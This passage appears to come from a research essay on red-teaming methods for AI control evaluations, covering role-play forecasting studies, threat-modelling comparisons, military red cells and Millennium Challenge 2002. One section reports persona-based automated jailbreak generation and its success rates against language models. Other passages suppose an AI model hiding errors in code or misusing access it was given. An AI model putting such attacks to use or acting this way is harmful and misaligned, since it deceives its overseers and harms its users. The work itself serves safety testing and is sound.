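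The exception was the artists' protest, a sit-in at a Dutch museum to win more government support. Four of the fourteen role plays ended with the government giving in, as it really did. Participants chose from six possible outcomes, so random guessing would get four or more of fourteen right about one time in five. A popular article by Knowledge at Wharton makes the result look astonishing by putting the number of possible outcomes at more than 500.

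For a red team, the game theorists are the closest match in these studies to outside analysts, because they read about the conflict and applied what they knew without taking part in it. But they don't seem to have done much formal analysis. Five economics students rated the game theorists' explanations in the 2002 study and gave them an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying game theory. The comparison is therefore with opinions that experts considered for about forty minutes, and a methodical search might do better.

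### Why interaction might matter

Armstrong's explanation is that each move changes the situation the other side faces. Suppose the supermarket complains about its share of the discount. Philco offers to pay more, the supermarket takes this as a sign that Philco is desperate and asks for something else, and Philco has to decide whether to walk out. Someone forecasting alone must guess every reply, and each guess depends on the ones before it. If she is right about each reply 80 per cent of the time, she will get four in a row right only 41 per cent of the time. She also has to argue for both sides, which makes it hard to come up with replies she doesn't expect. In a role play, each player needs to think only about his own next move, and someone else supplies the reply.

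The students playing the supermarket knew nothing about the real one except what was on the page, so their replies contained no inside information. This differs from the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, where letting people question their partners improved accuracy. The method apparently works because ordinary people under similar pressures tend to reach the same outcome as the real parties.

Role players had also read descriptions of their roles, which might have helped by itself. To check this, Armstrong gave the role descriptions in the supermarket and museum cases to 48 pairs of students, asked them to discuss the situation from the decision makers' point of view, and had them predict the outcome. Their predictions were almost identical to those of pairs who had never seen the roles. Armstrong concluded that the improvement in those two cases came from the interaction between role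 players. Discussion alone doesn't explain it, because these pairs also discussed the situation. Extra time doesn't seem to explain it either, since game theorists who spent longer on a case were hardly more accurate.

Still, the role players differed from the 48 pairs in more than having an opponent. They also belonged to one side, wanted something, and had to decide rather than predict. Nobody tested people who played one side alone, said "I", and chose each move without anyone replying. That condition would separate the effect of the opponent from the effects of the other differences, and it is the closest to a tester role-playing an AI model alone.

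The Panalba case suggests that taking a role and discussing the decision with colleagues can change people's choices a great deal, even without an opponent. Seven players formed each company board and were told that an unbiased group of scientists wanted the drug off the market. No one played the regulator. Of the 83 boards, 76 per cent chose to keep selling the drug and fight any ban, as the real company did, while only 34 per cent of 64 outside forecasters predicted this. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as themselves, 2 per cent chose that option.

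The discussion may have mattered as much as the role. Armstrong cites a study by Brief and colleagues (1991) in which 44 people each played a board member who could not attend the meeting and had to send in a vote. Thirty-nine per cent voted to withdraw the drug, but when people met as boards, no board did. If boards of seven had simply counted such individual votes, about 27 per cent would have had a majority for withdrawal, so something in the meetings apparently moved people further towards the real board's decision. However, 84 per cent of the game theorists got this case right without role play, so it is not the only way to see that a company may put profit first.

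More evidence comes from role play of a procedure instead of a negotiation. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 65 per cent of participants followed orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum level. Fourteen psychology students had expected 1 per cent to do so. Mixon (1972) had thirty people act out the participant's part, and 80 per cent continued to the maximum. This was an overestimate, but much closer than the students' guess. Going through a situation step by step may reveal pressures that a summary doesn't, even when the other side is following a script.

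### Armstrong's conditions

Armstrong expects role play to be most useful when two parties interact, they are in conflict, and one of them is considering a large change outside experts' experience. The advantage may disappear when there are many parties. Starting in 1908, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict whom an American political party would nominate for president. In the years when opinion polls were also available, the conventions and the polls were each right eight times out of twelve.

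His advice on running the sessions is mostly about realism. Besides casting people who resemble the real parties, he gives these rules:

- Players should read their role before they read about the situation, because a role affects how people interpret the facts.
- They should get an accurate description of about a page and act out their responses by talking or writing.
- An organiser should run about ten sessions, half of them with a second, independently written description, and add more if the results vary widely.

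The evidence for these rules is uneven. Armstrong himself thinks casting is probably not critical, since a 1977 review of political role play found similar results with experts and novices. Green assigned "natural leaders" and "quantitative analysis experts" to suitable roles in eight of his seventeen steel-plant groups. Five of those eight got the right answer, as did five of the other nine. Green also describes a New Zealand electricity company whose executives played the managers of rival generators. They ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs, and one of them said later that it "had already foretold the future". These players resembled the people they represented, but the story is weak evidence, since the company remembers it because the forecast came true.

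Armstrong leaves open whether players should act as they themselves would in the role or as they believe the real person would. The choice can change the outcome substantially, so he suggests running some sessions each way and trusting the forecast less if the results differ.

### Reasons for caution

Eight or nine conflicts is a small sample, and most of them had only ten to twenty-two role plays each. Six correct out of ten, as in the football case, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The case for the method therefore rests on its consistent results across conflicts, and those conflicts may not be typical. Armstrong warns that researchers who look for interesting past events may pick ones that surprised everybody. In the table, unaided students did worse than chance in three of the cases, which suggests that the true outcomes were unusually hard to believe.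 However, Green found that simulated interaction reduced the game theorists' errors by about as much in the four cases they found easiest (49 per cent) as in the four they found hardest (45 per cent). Surprising cases may exaggerate the method's advantage, but they probably don't explain all of it.

Researchers also drew up most of the short lists of outcomes after the conflicts were over, when they knew what had happened. In three of the eight cases, most of the five independent raters thought that none of the options completely matched the real decision. Green had the raters score how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Simulated interaction still scored higher, averaging 6.6 against 4.3 for the game theorists and 4.1 for random choice.

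Most of this evidence comes from Armstrong and Green, who worked together. Armstrong supplied four of the six cases in the 2002 study and most of the role-play results for those four. He says he expected reviewers to reject the paper because its findings were unwelcome, so he arranged with the journal's editor to promise Green that it would be published if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. Some reviewers objected that there were too few participants, that procedures varied between sessions, and that participants might have behaved as the researchers hoped. The last objection seems weak, since players who didn't know the real outcome could hardly aim for it, and the person who ran the 1986 sessions didn't know it either. Armstrong asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work. No independent team appears to have repeated the same comparison,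 which is a pity, because the materials are cheap and the claimed effect is very large.

### When one side is a model

Simulated interaction's forecasting record comes from cases where the parties were human. Students could stand in for union officials because they shared the relevant reactions, such as resenting an insulting offer or wanting to go home with a deal. The finding that casting hardly matters comes from swapping one kind of person for another, so it is weak evidence about swapping a person for a machine. Other evidence is needed to establish how far people and models differ, and the forecasting results can't be assumed to carry over to models.

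Armstrong's two possible instructions correspond roughly to simulation and theory. Both are risky when the role being played is an AI model, because the first produces a human's decision and the second is close to role thinking. A tester could benefit from having someone reply to her, but the replies would not correct a wrong idea of the model's goals.

Role play is better justified for the part of the exercise that involves people. Suppose a company wants to know what its staff would do if a useful AI system began to behave oddly on a Friday afternoon. The engineer on call, the security officer and the manager who has promised a customer results by Monday are people with conflicting aims, much like the nurses and their employers. Acting the scene out may well predict their decisions better than asking an expert, even if the person playing the model is unconvincing, as long as the model's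 moves are ones it could really make. Testers do not need to role-play a software filter, because they can run it and see what it does.

### Predicting a decision and inventing an attack

Forecasting differs from red-teaming even when humans play every role. The participants matched their decision to one of a few options that someone else had written. A tester looking for attacks has no such list, and the most important attack may be one that nobody would have thought to include. Green states that he did not examine how useful the methods are for generating strategic ideas. Armstrong suggests that role players who are free to choose any outcome might think of some that experts had missed. This is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

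The two jobs also benefit from different results. Suppose Ruth runs ten sessions in which colleagues play Martin, the salesman who pads his expenses, against an accounts clerk. In eight of them Martin rounds up his mileage. In one he claims the same dinner twice, and in another he waits until the clerk is on holiday. A forecaster would report that Martin will probably round up his mileage and would count the other two sessions as misses. But if Ruth wants to close the gaps in her policy, she has learned most from those two. If all ten sessions had ended with the mileage, she could have made a more confident forecast but would have found fewer gaps.

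Role play can still help with the search by making people take an unwelcome possibility seriously. Armstrong was one of the editors of an academic journal who negotiated a new contract with its publisher, and he was confident that they would reach an agreement. Of 25 opinions collected, 12 per cent predicted that the talks would fail, but 42 per cent of the role plays ended in failure, and so did the real talks. The role plays would still have led to a forecast of agreement, but they would have been a useful warning, and Armstrong regretted that nobody had run them before the negotiation. However, a breakdown in talks was already on the list of possible outcomes, and the role plays only made it look more likely.

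## Security studies that compare ways of finding attacks

Software engineers who do threat modelling have to think of the attacks themselves, whereas the students in the forecasting experiments chose from a short list of outcomes. The engineers make a simplified picture of a system, often before it is built, and use the picture to list ways someone could abuse the system. The US Department of Defense requires threat modelling for the systems it acquires, and many companies do it too, so engineers have many methods to choose from. Some methods start from the system and others from the attacker. Comparing these methods is probably the closest security research has come to testing outside analysis against taking the adversary's role.

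### Three ways to look for threats

Engineers who use STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented in 1999 and Microsoft later adopted, work through the parts of a system one at a time. As Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues explain in *Threat Modeling* (2018), a survey of twelve methods, they first draw a diagram of how data moves between the system's users, programs and files. They then check the diagram for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell the name. Ruth, the finance manager with the expenses system, might fill in the list like this:

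| Threat | Meaning | Example from the expenses system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | Martin files a claim from a colleague's account |
| Tampering | Changing data | He raises the amount after his manager has approved it |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for something | He says he never filed the claim |
| Information disclosure | Giving information to someone with no right to it | The system lets him read a colleague's medical receipts |
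| Denial of service | Using up what the system needs to work | He files so many claims that the office can't pay anyone |
| Elevation of privilege | Doing something without authorisation | He approves his own claim |

If all six threats applied to every part, a system with ten parts would need sixty checks and one with fifty would need three hundred. None of the six quite covers Martin, the salesman who rounds up his mileage, because he uses his own account, has permission to file claims, and doesn't alter anyone's records. An engineer going through the diagram might still think of his case, but the list wouldn't help her do so. Engineers could similarly overlook an AI model that misuses access its developers deliberately gave it.

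Security Cards, from the University of Washington, replace the checklist with a deck of 42 cards. Nine cover the effects an attack could have on people, and the rest cover the adversary's motives (thirteen), resources (eleven) and methods (nine). A team reads the cards, sorts them by how relevant and risky they are for its system, and brainstorms. Ruth's team might think of a trainee who submits absurd claims to see what happens after reading the card for curiosity or boredom, or of a director whose claims nobody dares to query after reading the one for impunity.

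Persona non Grata, from DePaul University, is a method for describing one unwelcome user in detail. The engineer writes down the attacker's motives, goals, skills and equipment, and how he plans to get away with it. She then works out which misuses of the system would serve his goals. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, gives the example of Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority and then failed to get a job there. Mike wants to make sewage leak into parks and rivers and have it look like a malfunction. He knows the equipment well and can get hold of some, and his possible attacks follow from that. Mead based him on Vitek Boden, who was convicted over a release of sewage in Queensland in 2000.

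In Persona non Grata, the engineer writes about Mike as "he" and never has to choose actions as Mike, so the results show only how describing an attacker affects the search for attacks.

### The Software Engineering Institute's comparison

Nancy Mead and her colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the three methods in 2015 and 2016. More than 250 people took part, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to one of two systems, a drone or a program for aircraft maintenance data. The team then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The researchers checked the threats that the teams reported against those that professionals had found. Mead's slides include the number of teams and how far they agreed, and *Cyber Threat Modeling* (2016), a post that she co-wrote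 for the institute, adds the false positives:

| Method | Teams | Range of threat types | False positives | Agreement between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | In between | Few | Low |
| Security Cards | 23 | Widest | Many | Low |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | Narrowest | Few | High |

No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Together, the teams using cards found almost every type of threat, but each team found only some types, and these varied greatly from team to team. The teams using personas kept finding the same few types. What each team using STRIDE reported seemed to depend mostly on its members' background and experience.

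A company that can afford only one team may welcome agreement among persona teams, because it suggests that another team would have reported much the same threats. A company that can afford five teams would be better off if they disagreed. Suppose there are twenty threats and every team finds six. Five persona teams that all find the same six give the company only six threats, while five card teams that each find six at random find about seventeen between them (20 × (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 16.6). Real teams fall somewhere between these extremes, but the institute's summaries don't include the overlap between teams' lists, which is needed to determine where.

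The false positives are also a smaller problem than they seem. Mead notes that the threats missing from the experts' set "may be false positives or just unusual", so some could be real attacks that the professionals had not thought of, which are what a red team most wants. The students were working from written descriptions and couldn't test the attacks to find out. Testers of an AI system often can, and when each test takes only a few minutes, a long list of doubtful threats is less of a burden than when an engineer has to spend a week investigating each one.

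The widest and the narrowest results in the table both came from methods that focus on the attacker, Security Cards and personas, so the table doesn't show that taking the attacker's view narrows the search. Of the 42 Security Cards, 33 are about the adversary. A follow-up paper also called *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Frye and Woody, 2018) classes both cards and personas as attacker-focused and STRIDE as defender-focused. The difference may be that a persona team thinks about one attacker at length, while a card team considers dozens of motives and methods briefly. If so, a tester who spends a whole day playing one AI model with one goal should expect to find a narrow set of attacks, and changing the goal every hour might widen it.

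Critics of personas offer another explanation for the narrow results. A team that imagines a foreign government attacking its system tends to expect a sophisticated attack and may overlook much simpler ways for the government to get in. Testers who imagine a brilliant AI model could likewise miss an ordinary error in the system's permissions.

The methods differed in several ways besides perspective. STRIDE requires a data-flow diagram, so Mead regards it as suited to a slightly later stage of design than the other two. It also comes with a fixed checklist, while people using the cards are encouraged to be inventive. Practice could have improved a team's results with whichever method it learned later. Two of the three universities that taught the methods had each invented one of them, and their teachers may have been keener on their own. The study can therefore show how each method performed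 as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of thinking about an attacker.

In its post announcing the results, the institute warned that "this is just one study" and asked for replications. Some independent evidence on STRIDE comes from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, in which Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 computer science students in the last year of their master's degree use the method. Shevchenko and colleagues report that the study found a moderately low rate of false positives and a moderately high rate of missed threats. That agrees with the institute's results, but the study didn't compare STRIDE with an attacker-focused method.

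### Pooling personas and adding cards

Since every team missed so much, Mead's group next tried combining the work of many people. Working in teams of three or four, 108 students from two introductory information security courses wrote personas for a drone system. A human analyst then used a procedure based on machine learning to identify the targets of the attacks, lay out the ways of attacking each one, merge the separate threats into new personas and remove duplicates.

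Personas were an odd choice for pooling, given how much persona teams had agreed with one another. Giving an attacker a new motive doesn't necessarily reveal a new weakness. In one of Mead's diagrams, all the attackers target the lead drone in a group, including an angry engineer, a bored and greedy pilot, an activist and a famous hacker who wants recognition. Two of the attacks in the diagram amount to putting that drone out of action.

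It is unclear whether the merged set covered more threats than one good team would have found. Mead notes that there was only one case, that the participants were students, and that the researchers did not evaluate their one merged example quantitatively. Spears (2017) likewise presents the merging as a proof of concept in *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling*.

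The institute's other response was a hybrid method that combines Security Cards with personas. *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* (2018), another post from the institute, explains that engineers couldn't simply apply the existing methods one after another, because they had different inputs and outputs. The hybrid has five steps:

1. Engineers agree on what the system is for and which assets they want to protect.
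2. Users, developers and security experts brainstorm with the cards, recording possible attackers and ways to attack. They keep even the ideas that seem unlikely or illogical.
3. They drop the attackers who are improbable or have no realistic way in, and write out in detail how the others would misuse the system.
4. They summarise each threat: who acts, why, against what, how, and how bad the result would be.
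5. They carry out a formal risk assessment.

This order makes sense because the team searches widely before it checks which attackers could plausibly do what it has imagined. In a red team, outside analysts could do the wide search, and role players could then try to carry out each attack from the model's position, with only the model's knowledge and tools. But the third step, dropping attackers who seem improbable, may throw out the unusual attacks that the cards were supposed to produce. Mead suggests measuring this by comparing the discarded items with a list of real threats.

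There is little evidence that the hybrid works. The institute applied it to one of its own small examples and then to a real, medium-sized project. *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) reports that the researchers tailored the method to the interests of the project's managers and could not draw general conclusions. Shevchenko, Frye and Woody call the earlier study of the hybrid inconclusive, although they credit the method with consistent results in one of their tables.

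### Whether engineers know how attackers think

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, thinks telling engineers to think like an attacker is a mistake. He used the phrase himself when he first joined the company. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, he recalls a developer who took him aside after a meeting in 2006 and swore at him. The developer said he had no idea how an attacker thought, and that if Shostack expected him to read a book about it, Shostack could write the features customers were paying for in the meantime.

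Shostack supports the developer with an example from intelligence. President Obama once said that Libya was more divided between tribes than American analysts had expected. Shostack argues that if a service with a budget in the billions could misjudge a society that wasn't trying to hide, ordinary engineers have little chance of thinking like a foreign army's hackers. He advises engineers to start from what they are building, and says they should still pay attention to what real attackers do but don't need to think like them.

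In *Who Are We Kidding with Attacker-Centered Threat Modeling?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he adds that lists of attackers have gaps. For a book, he had collected every serious grouping of attackers he could find. He later read an article about children getting around the time limits on their phones, and realised that none of the groupings included children. They also left out family members and former partners, who often have access to a victim's devices and are very hard to guard against.

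The gaps in attacker lists matter less in a control evaluation, because the evaluators have already decided that the attacker is the model. Not knowing how the attacker thinks matters more, at least for realism. The Microsoft developer had presumably met people who cheat, but most testers have no comparable experience of being a language model. However, Shostack was advising people whose main job was to write software, while a full-time red team, like a military red cell, can set aside time to study its opponent.

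Starting from the system doesn't remove the need for expertise either. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, says the company designed its four-step process for engineers with "a modicum of security expertise". The Software Engineering Institute recommends STRIDE for teams that lack security experts, because the checklist keeps them from reporting many false threats, but the STRIDE teams' results still seemed to depend on who was in the team. Shostack's case against thinking like an attacker rests on an anecdote, an analogy and some missing categories, and the one comparison available doesn't show that his alternative finds more threats.

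The dispute with Shostack is over whether people need to learn how attackers think in order to find threats, or only how to examine a system. The usual reply to him is that people can learn, and Shevchenko, Frye and Woody write that threat modelling is not an innate skill and improves with practice. Shostack would probably agree, since *Experimental Approaches* (2014), a chapter of his textbook, opens by saying that people with diverse backgrounds can use current methods to find threats.

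Experiments on training don't settle that dispute. Sim, Hugenberg and colleagues gave computer security students a lesson on threat modelling that centred on marginalised and vulnerable groups, and found that it made them more likely to consider unique threats. A short lesson can change what people look for, but this one directed attention to the people an attack might hurt, so it isn't evidence that students can learn to think like the attacker. The result may even suggest that a red team could get new ideas by taking the victim's view.

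*The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, describes introducing threat modelling to New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. TechBeacon reports that the researchers taught 25 engineers, analysts, support staff and managers, and that 23 were still using the ideas in daily work after thirty days. In the first four months, the organisation blocked 541 more intrusion attempts, caught attempts to hijack five privileged accounts and found three weaknesses in its servers. These results are encouraging for training in general, but they can't be credited to attacker thinking, because the staff learned a whole method of threat modelling. The number of blocked intrusions also depends on how many people attack.

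### Personas in automated attacks

Human teams are slow and expensive, but a language model can rewrite thousands of prompts to suit a persona. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) used this to run a much larger comparison in *Persona Teaming*, the preprint that preceded the 2026 paper *PersonaTeaming*. They added a persona to the instructions in RainbowPlus, a program in which a language model rewrites harmful requests using a menu of risk categories and a menu of attack styles. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote the prompts, answered them and judged whether its own answers were unsafe.

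In some conditions, the persona stayed fixed. In others, the program generated a new persona to suit the request, had a language model score the new and current personas from 0 to 1 for fit, and kept the higher-scoring one. Each condition ran for 200 rounds of ten prompts.

| Persona | Attack success rate | Share of rounds with a success | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (menus only) | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
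| Political strategist | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Generated experts | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Generated everyday users | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Generated experts, without menus | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Generated everyday users, without menus | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

Compared with using no persona, the generated experts roughly doubled the number of successful prompts, from about 220 to about 460 out of 2,000, but the number of rounds with at least one success rose only from 88 to 94. Most of the gain therefore came from more successes per successful round, which is less useful to a red team than succeeding where every earlier attempt had failed. The historical revisionist succeeded in more rounds (156).

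The last two rows are the most relevant to combining methods. Generated experts without the menus had a success rate of 0.16, the menus without a persona had 0.11, and the two together had 0.23. The menus resemble outside analysis because someone made them by classifying risks and techniques, so the result modestly supports using personas and outside analysis together. A persona isn't always a good substitute for the menus, since everyday-user personas without them did worse than the menus alone.

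Deng and colleagues were aware that counting repeated words is a crude way to measure variety, so they tried another. They used software that turns each prompt into a point in space, with similar meanings close together. For every successful prompt, they drew an arrow to it from the nearest prompt that had failed. The arrow represents the change that turned a failure into a success. If the arrows point in different directions, the attacks presumably work in different ways. The average distance between *n* arrows *a* is

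2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖, summed over all pairs.

This came to 0.92 with no persona, 0.96 for the historical revisionist, 0.97 for generated experts and 1.11 for generated everyday users. By this measure, the historical revisionist produced slightly more variety than the menus with no persona, although its prompts shared more words. Neither this measure nor the count of repeated words measures coverage.

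When the 2026 paper extended the test to six models, the expert personas kept their advantage. The historical revisionist again had the highest rate (0.257, against 0.153 without a persona), and the political strategist raised the rate by 37 per cent. The two fixed everyday-user personas, which had seemed slightly helpful in the preprint, did slightly worse than the menus alone across the six models. Deng and colleagues explain that everyday personas were effective against smaller models but less so against more robust ones.

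Results for a single persona can be unstable. In the preprint, the yoga instructor's prompts were less varied in wording than those written without a persona (0.54 against 0.61). Over six models, however, they were more varied. Testing one everyday persona on one model could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about everyday personas in general. The exact rates may no longer apply, because all six target models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

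Another, simpler explanation may be that the best persona, the historical revisionist, worked mainly because it made the program use one attack style more often. That style happened to match the persona's profession, was already available to the program, and accounted for many of the successes without a persona. If this explanation is right, an analyst who knew which style worked could have got much of the benefit by writing it into the instructions, without a persona.

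Deng and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from the adversary's motives, but even if it does, a language model turned those motives into attacks. The model was trained on a vast amount of text about political strategists and can imitate one quickly. A human tester given the same description may not use it as well, or may think of things the model would not. The personas also only describe people who use a model, and none of them describes a model itself.

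### Writing as "I"

The evidence about people comes from the eleven practitioners in the 2026 study, who held back more when they wrote as "I". Ten of them wrote at least one persona about themselves, and the eleventh told the researchers that they would rather write a fictional character.

The practitioner who "kept pulling back" when writing as "I" also wrote the most personas, made only three edits to the resulting prompts, and had no successful attacks in the researchers' count. Another wrote four personas, made nine edits and had four successes. Across the group, people who edited more tended to have more successes (a correlation of 0.79, with a margin of error from 0.35 to 0.94). Lack of editing therefore explains the first practitioner's failure at least as well as writing in the first person does. The count may also be incomplete, since elsewhere in the paper Deng and colleagues describe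 the same practitioner succeeding after a suggestion from the program.

The correlation suggests that persistence is more productive than inventing characters, perhaps because an attacker who changes a failed attempt slightly and tries again learns from each failure. But people may also have kept editing because their attacks were starting to work. A red team that switches roles often might search more widely, as the results with Security Cards suggest, but have too little time to make any one attack succeed.

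All the practitioners were surprised by some of the prompts that the program made from their personas, and said they would not have thought of those directions. They found even unrealistic prompts useful as provocations. Several said that the program's suggestions helped them stop repeating themselves. This is the study's best sign that personas lead to different attacks, although it rests on what people said, not on a count. The benefit resembles that of live play, because the new ideas came from something other than the tester. Writing a persona without a program to develop it might not have had the same effect.

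The practitioners came from the researchers' own networks. They always used personas last, after practising on the same kind of task, which could have made personas look more useful than they are. Tiredness could have had the opposite effect. Deng and colleagues treat their numerical findings as hypotheses. The evidence that practitioners were reluctant to write as "I" is weaker still, because the researchers did not measure how far anyone held back.

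If the reluctance is real, a red team can remedy it with little effort. Deng and colleagues suggest letting testers switch between the first and third person depending on the task, and giving them a fictional backstory so that pushing boundaries doesn't feel like admitting something about themselves. They warn that the added distance may make the results less true to real people's experience. This probably matters little when a tester plays an AI model, because her own experience was never a good guide to the model's.

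The practitioners were also trying to make a model produce offensive or dangerous text, which many people would be embarrassed to ask for in their own name. Someone who plays a model that hides errors in software might feel no embarrassment, or she might hold back because the software belongs to colleagues she likes.

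## Military and intelligence practice

Armed forces and intelligence agencies assign people to speak as the adversary, and their manuals specify who should do it and how. The UK Ministry of Defence calls a group that does this a red cell. It uses "red team" for a group that tests its own side's plan by checking the sources behind it, questioning its assumptions, or supposing that it has failed and working backwards to the cause.

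The ministry suggests about six people for a red team and wants some of them to know nothing about the subject, because newcomers bring fresh ideas. For a red cell, however, it calls expertise about the adversary "critically important".

Other organisations use the names differently. A U.S. Army manual on intelligence analysis lists "Red Hat/Team Analysis" as a single technique, roughly equivalent to what the British would call red-cell work. The CIA has a unit called the Red Cell, but the teaching notes for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* class its memos as alternative analysis. One memo, from 2010, considers what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, which an analyst could write about without playing a role.

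### How a red cell works

The ministry first advises keeping a red cell small and separate from its own side's planners and intelligence staff, if possible in another building, so that its members don't know what their own side intends. They then don't have to feign ignorance, whereas the finance manager Ruth had to pretend not to know how many claims the accounts office checks.

Next, the members need to understand the adversary's politics, economy, society, armed forces, legal constraints and physical surroundings. They use this to work out the adversary's attitude to the question at hand, which they trace to the conditions it faces and its beliefs, motives and values. In the ministry's worked example, a cell asks whether a country at war will sign a peace agreement. The war has wrecked the country's economy and its leaders crave recognition, which are both reasons to sign. But the leaders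 also think the peace brokers are self-serving, and they blame the cell's own country for starting the war. The cell lists the reasons for signing on the left of a single page and the reasons against on the right.

A careful outsider could fill in that page without saying "I". The *Red Team Handbook* (2012) from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the US Army's school for red-teamers, goes further into the role. It calls for experts who know how the foreign leader thinks, not just people who speak the language. Some should have lived in the culture, share the leader's ethnic background or have worked in similar conditions. The experts then ask themselves questions as the leader, such as "What would my peers, family, or tribe expect me to do?", how they would react to a piece of news, and whose opinion they would want.

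They write a set of memos to or from the leader that make or recommend decisions. A general's memo might read, "My cousin commands the northern garrison, and I will not move until he has been paid." The writers leave out the usual caveats and seldom clear the text with other experts, because the memos are meant to provoke.

In the handbook, the memos are also meant to give a prediction based on what is particular to this leader, not to cover every course of action. The technique therefore helps more with realism than with coverage.

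According to the handbook, analysts can never fully escape their own experience, but the technique can at least stop them from mirror imaging without noticing. Writing a memo alone is also close to role thinking, whereas a red cell that plays the enemy in a wargame gets replies from an opponent, as in the simulated interactions that produced much better forecasts.

### Mirror imaging and the call for experts

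The ministry illustrates mirror imaging with Pearl Harbor. American decision-makers knew from intelligence reports that Japanese authorities thought an attack on the United States risky and doubted they could win a long war. By American logic, Japan would therefore not attack. But the Japanese authorities did not expect a long war, because they believed the Americans would accept the loss of their fleet and quickly negotiate.

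An American officer asked to play a Japanese admiral could easily have made the same mistake. He would have known about the admiral's doubts, but he would have relied on his own belief about how Americans respond to an attack and sincerely concluded, in the first person, that attacking was madness. Speaking in the first person would not have helped, because he still would not have known how the admiral expected Americans to respond.

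The *Red Team Handbook* gives a more recent case. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, many analysts predicted that Saddam Hussein would burn the oil fields and open the dams to flood the south, but he did neither. According to a study quoted in the handbook, he expected his regime to survive and feared an uprising more than he feared the Americans, so he would need the oil to pay for his government afterwards and the bridges to move troops against any rebels.

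In both cases a single belief reversed the prediction, which is why the manuals call for people who know what the adversary believes. This fits Eyal and colleagues' finding that asking people about their views improved predictions, while imagining their perspective did not. Heuer warns in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that expertise alone does not protect an analyst from common errors in thinking. Someone who has studied a leader for twenty years may be reluctant to revise their view of him.

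Correcting for mirror imaging can go too far. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* that many biases have an opposite, and that a method aimed at one may push analysts into the other. The opposite of mirror imaging is seeing the adversary as more foreign than he is. A team told repeatedly that the adversary doesn't think as they do may stop considering that he might do the obvious thing.

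Pearl Harbor suggests that a person playing an AI model most needs to be told what the model believes about the people watching it, including what they check, how they would react to a small offence, and whether they are watching at all. Before the attack, the Americans misjudged what the Japanese expected the United States to do. Testers usually begin with what the model wants, but a player who isn't told what it believes about the people watching it will fill this in from her own knowledge of the office.

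### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known example of a player taking the enemy's part seriously comes from Millennium Challenge, a $250 million wargame that the US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002. The command wanted to test new ideas for winning wars quickly through better information. The scenario was set in 2007 and pitted "Blue", the American side, against "Red", a hostile country on the Gulf.

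Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, led the Red forces. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), presents one side's complaints in unusual detail. It stayed secret until the Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it.

Van Riper played a major general who commanded Red's south. He had no access to Blue's information and followed world events through the game's own news channel. He hid his plans from the ambassador who played Red's Supreme Leader. He suspected the ambassador of hiding things from him too, and the ambassador's notes later confirmed it. A diagram of Red's forces would not have shown this distrust.

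The general had several reasons to think war was coming whatever he did. The United States had announced a policy of striking first. Blue had moved large forces into the Gulf, sent his government a threatening note and set him a deadline of 27 July to meet eight demands. He tried twice to open talks and failed. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and Blue didn't react. Early the next morning a second group of Blue's amphibious ships came through the straits. Van Riper writes that the general saw no option but to strike first.

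According to the National Security Archive, Red defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes, partly by launching attacks from commercial ships. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage and listed major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The game's controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship. Van Riper says they arrived at this figure by working out how many ships Blue needed to carry on.

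Red's commanders also avoided communications that Blue could intercept, sending sensitive messages by courier and directing aircraft with lights on control towers. The controllers at first assumed that once Blue had destroyed part of Red's communications network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could monitor. Van Riper calls this assumption a mirror image and says it took detailed briefings to change the controllers' minds.

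The controllers limited Red in other ways, both before and after the attack, and usually gave a reason:

| What Red wanted to do | Why the controllers stopped or limited it |
|---|---|
| Lay mines and fire on ships from merchant vessels before the game began | Blue could not revise its orders in that period |
| Keep Blue guessing about who controlled the southern forces | Blue had too few people to handle the diplomacy |
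| Shoot down a transport aircraft | The computer running Blue's deployment could not stop to take account of it |
| Attack at night | There were too few staff to run the game round the clock |
| Use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland | It did not fit the general's "persona" |

On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. From then on, Van Riper says, Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy. The controllers had Red expose some of its air defences so that Blue could destroy them. When Blue's planners found they didn't have enough troops to take four islands, the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue couldn't find Van Riper's character, so the staff gave Blue the character's location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August.
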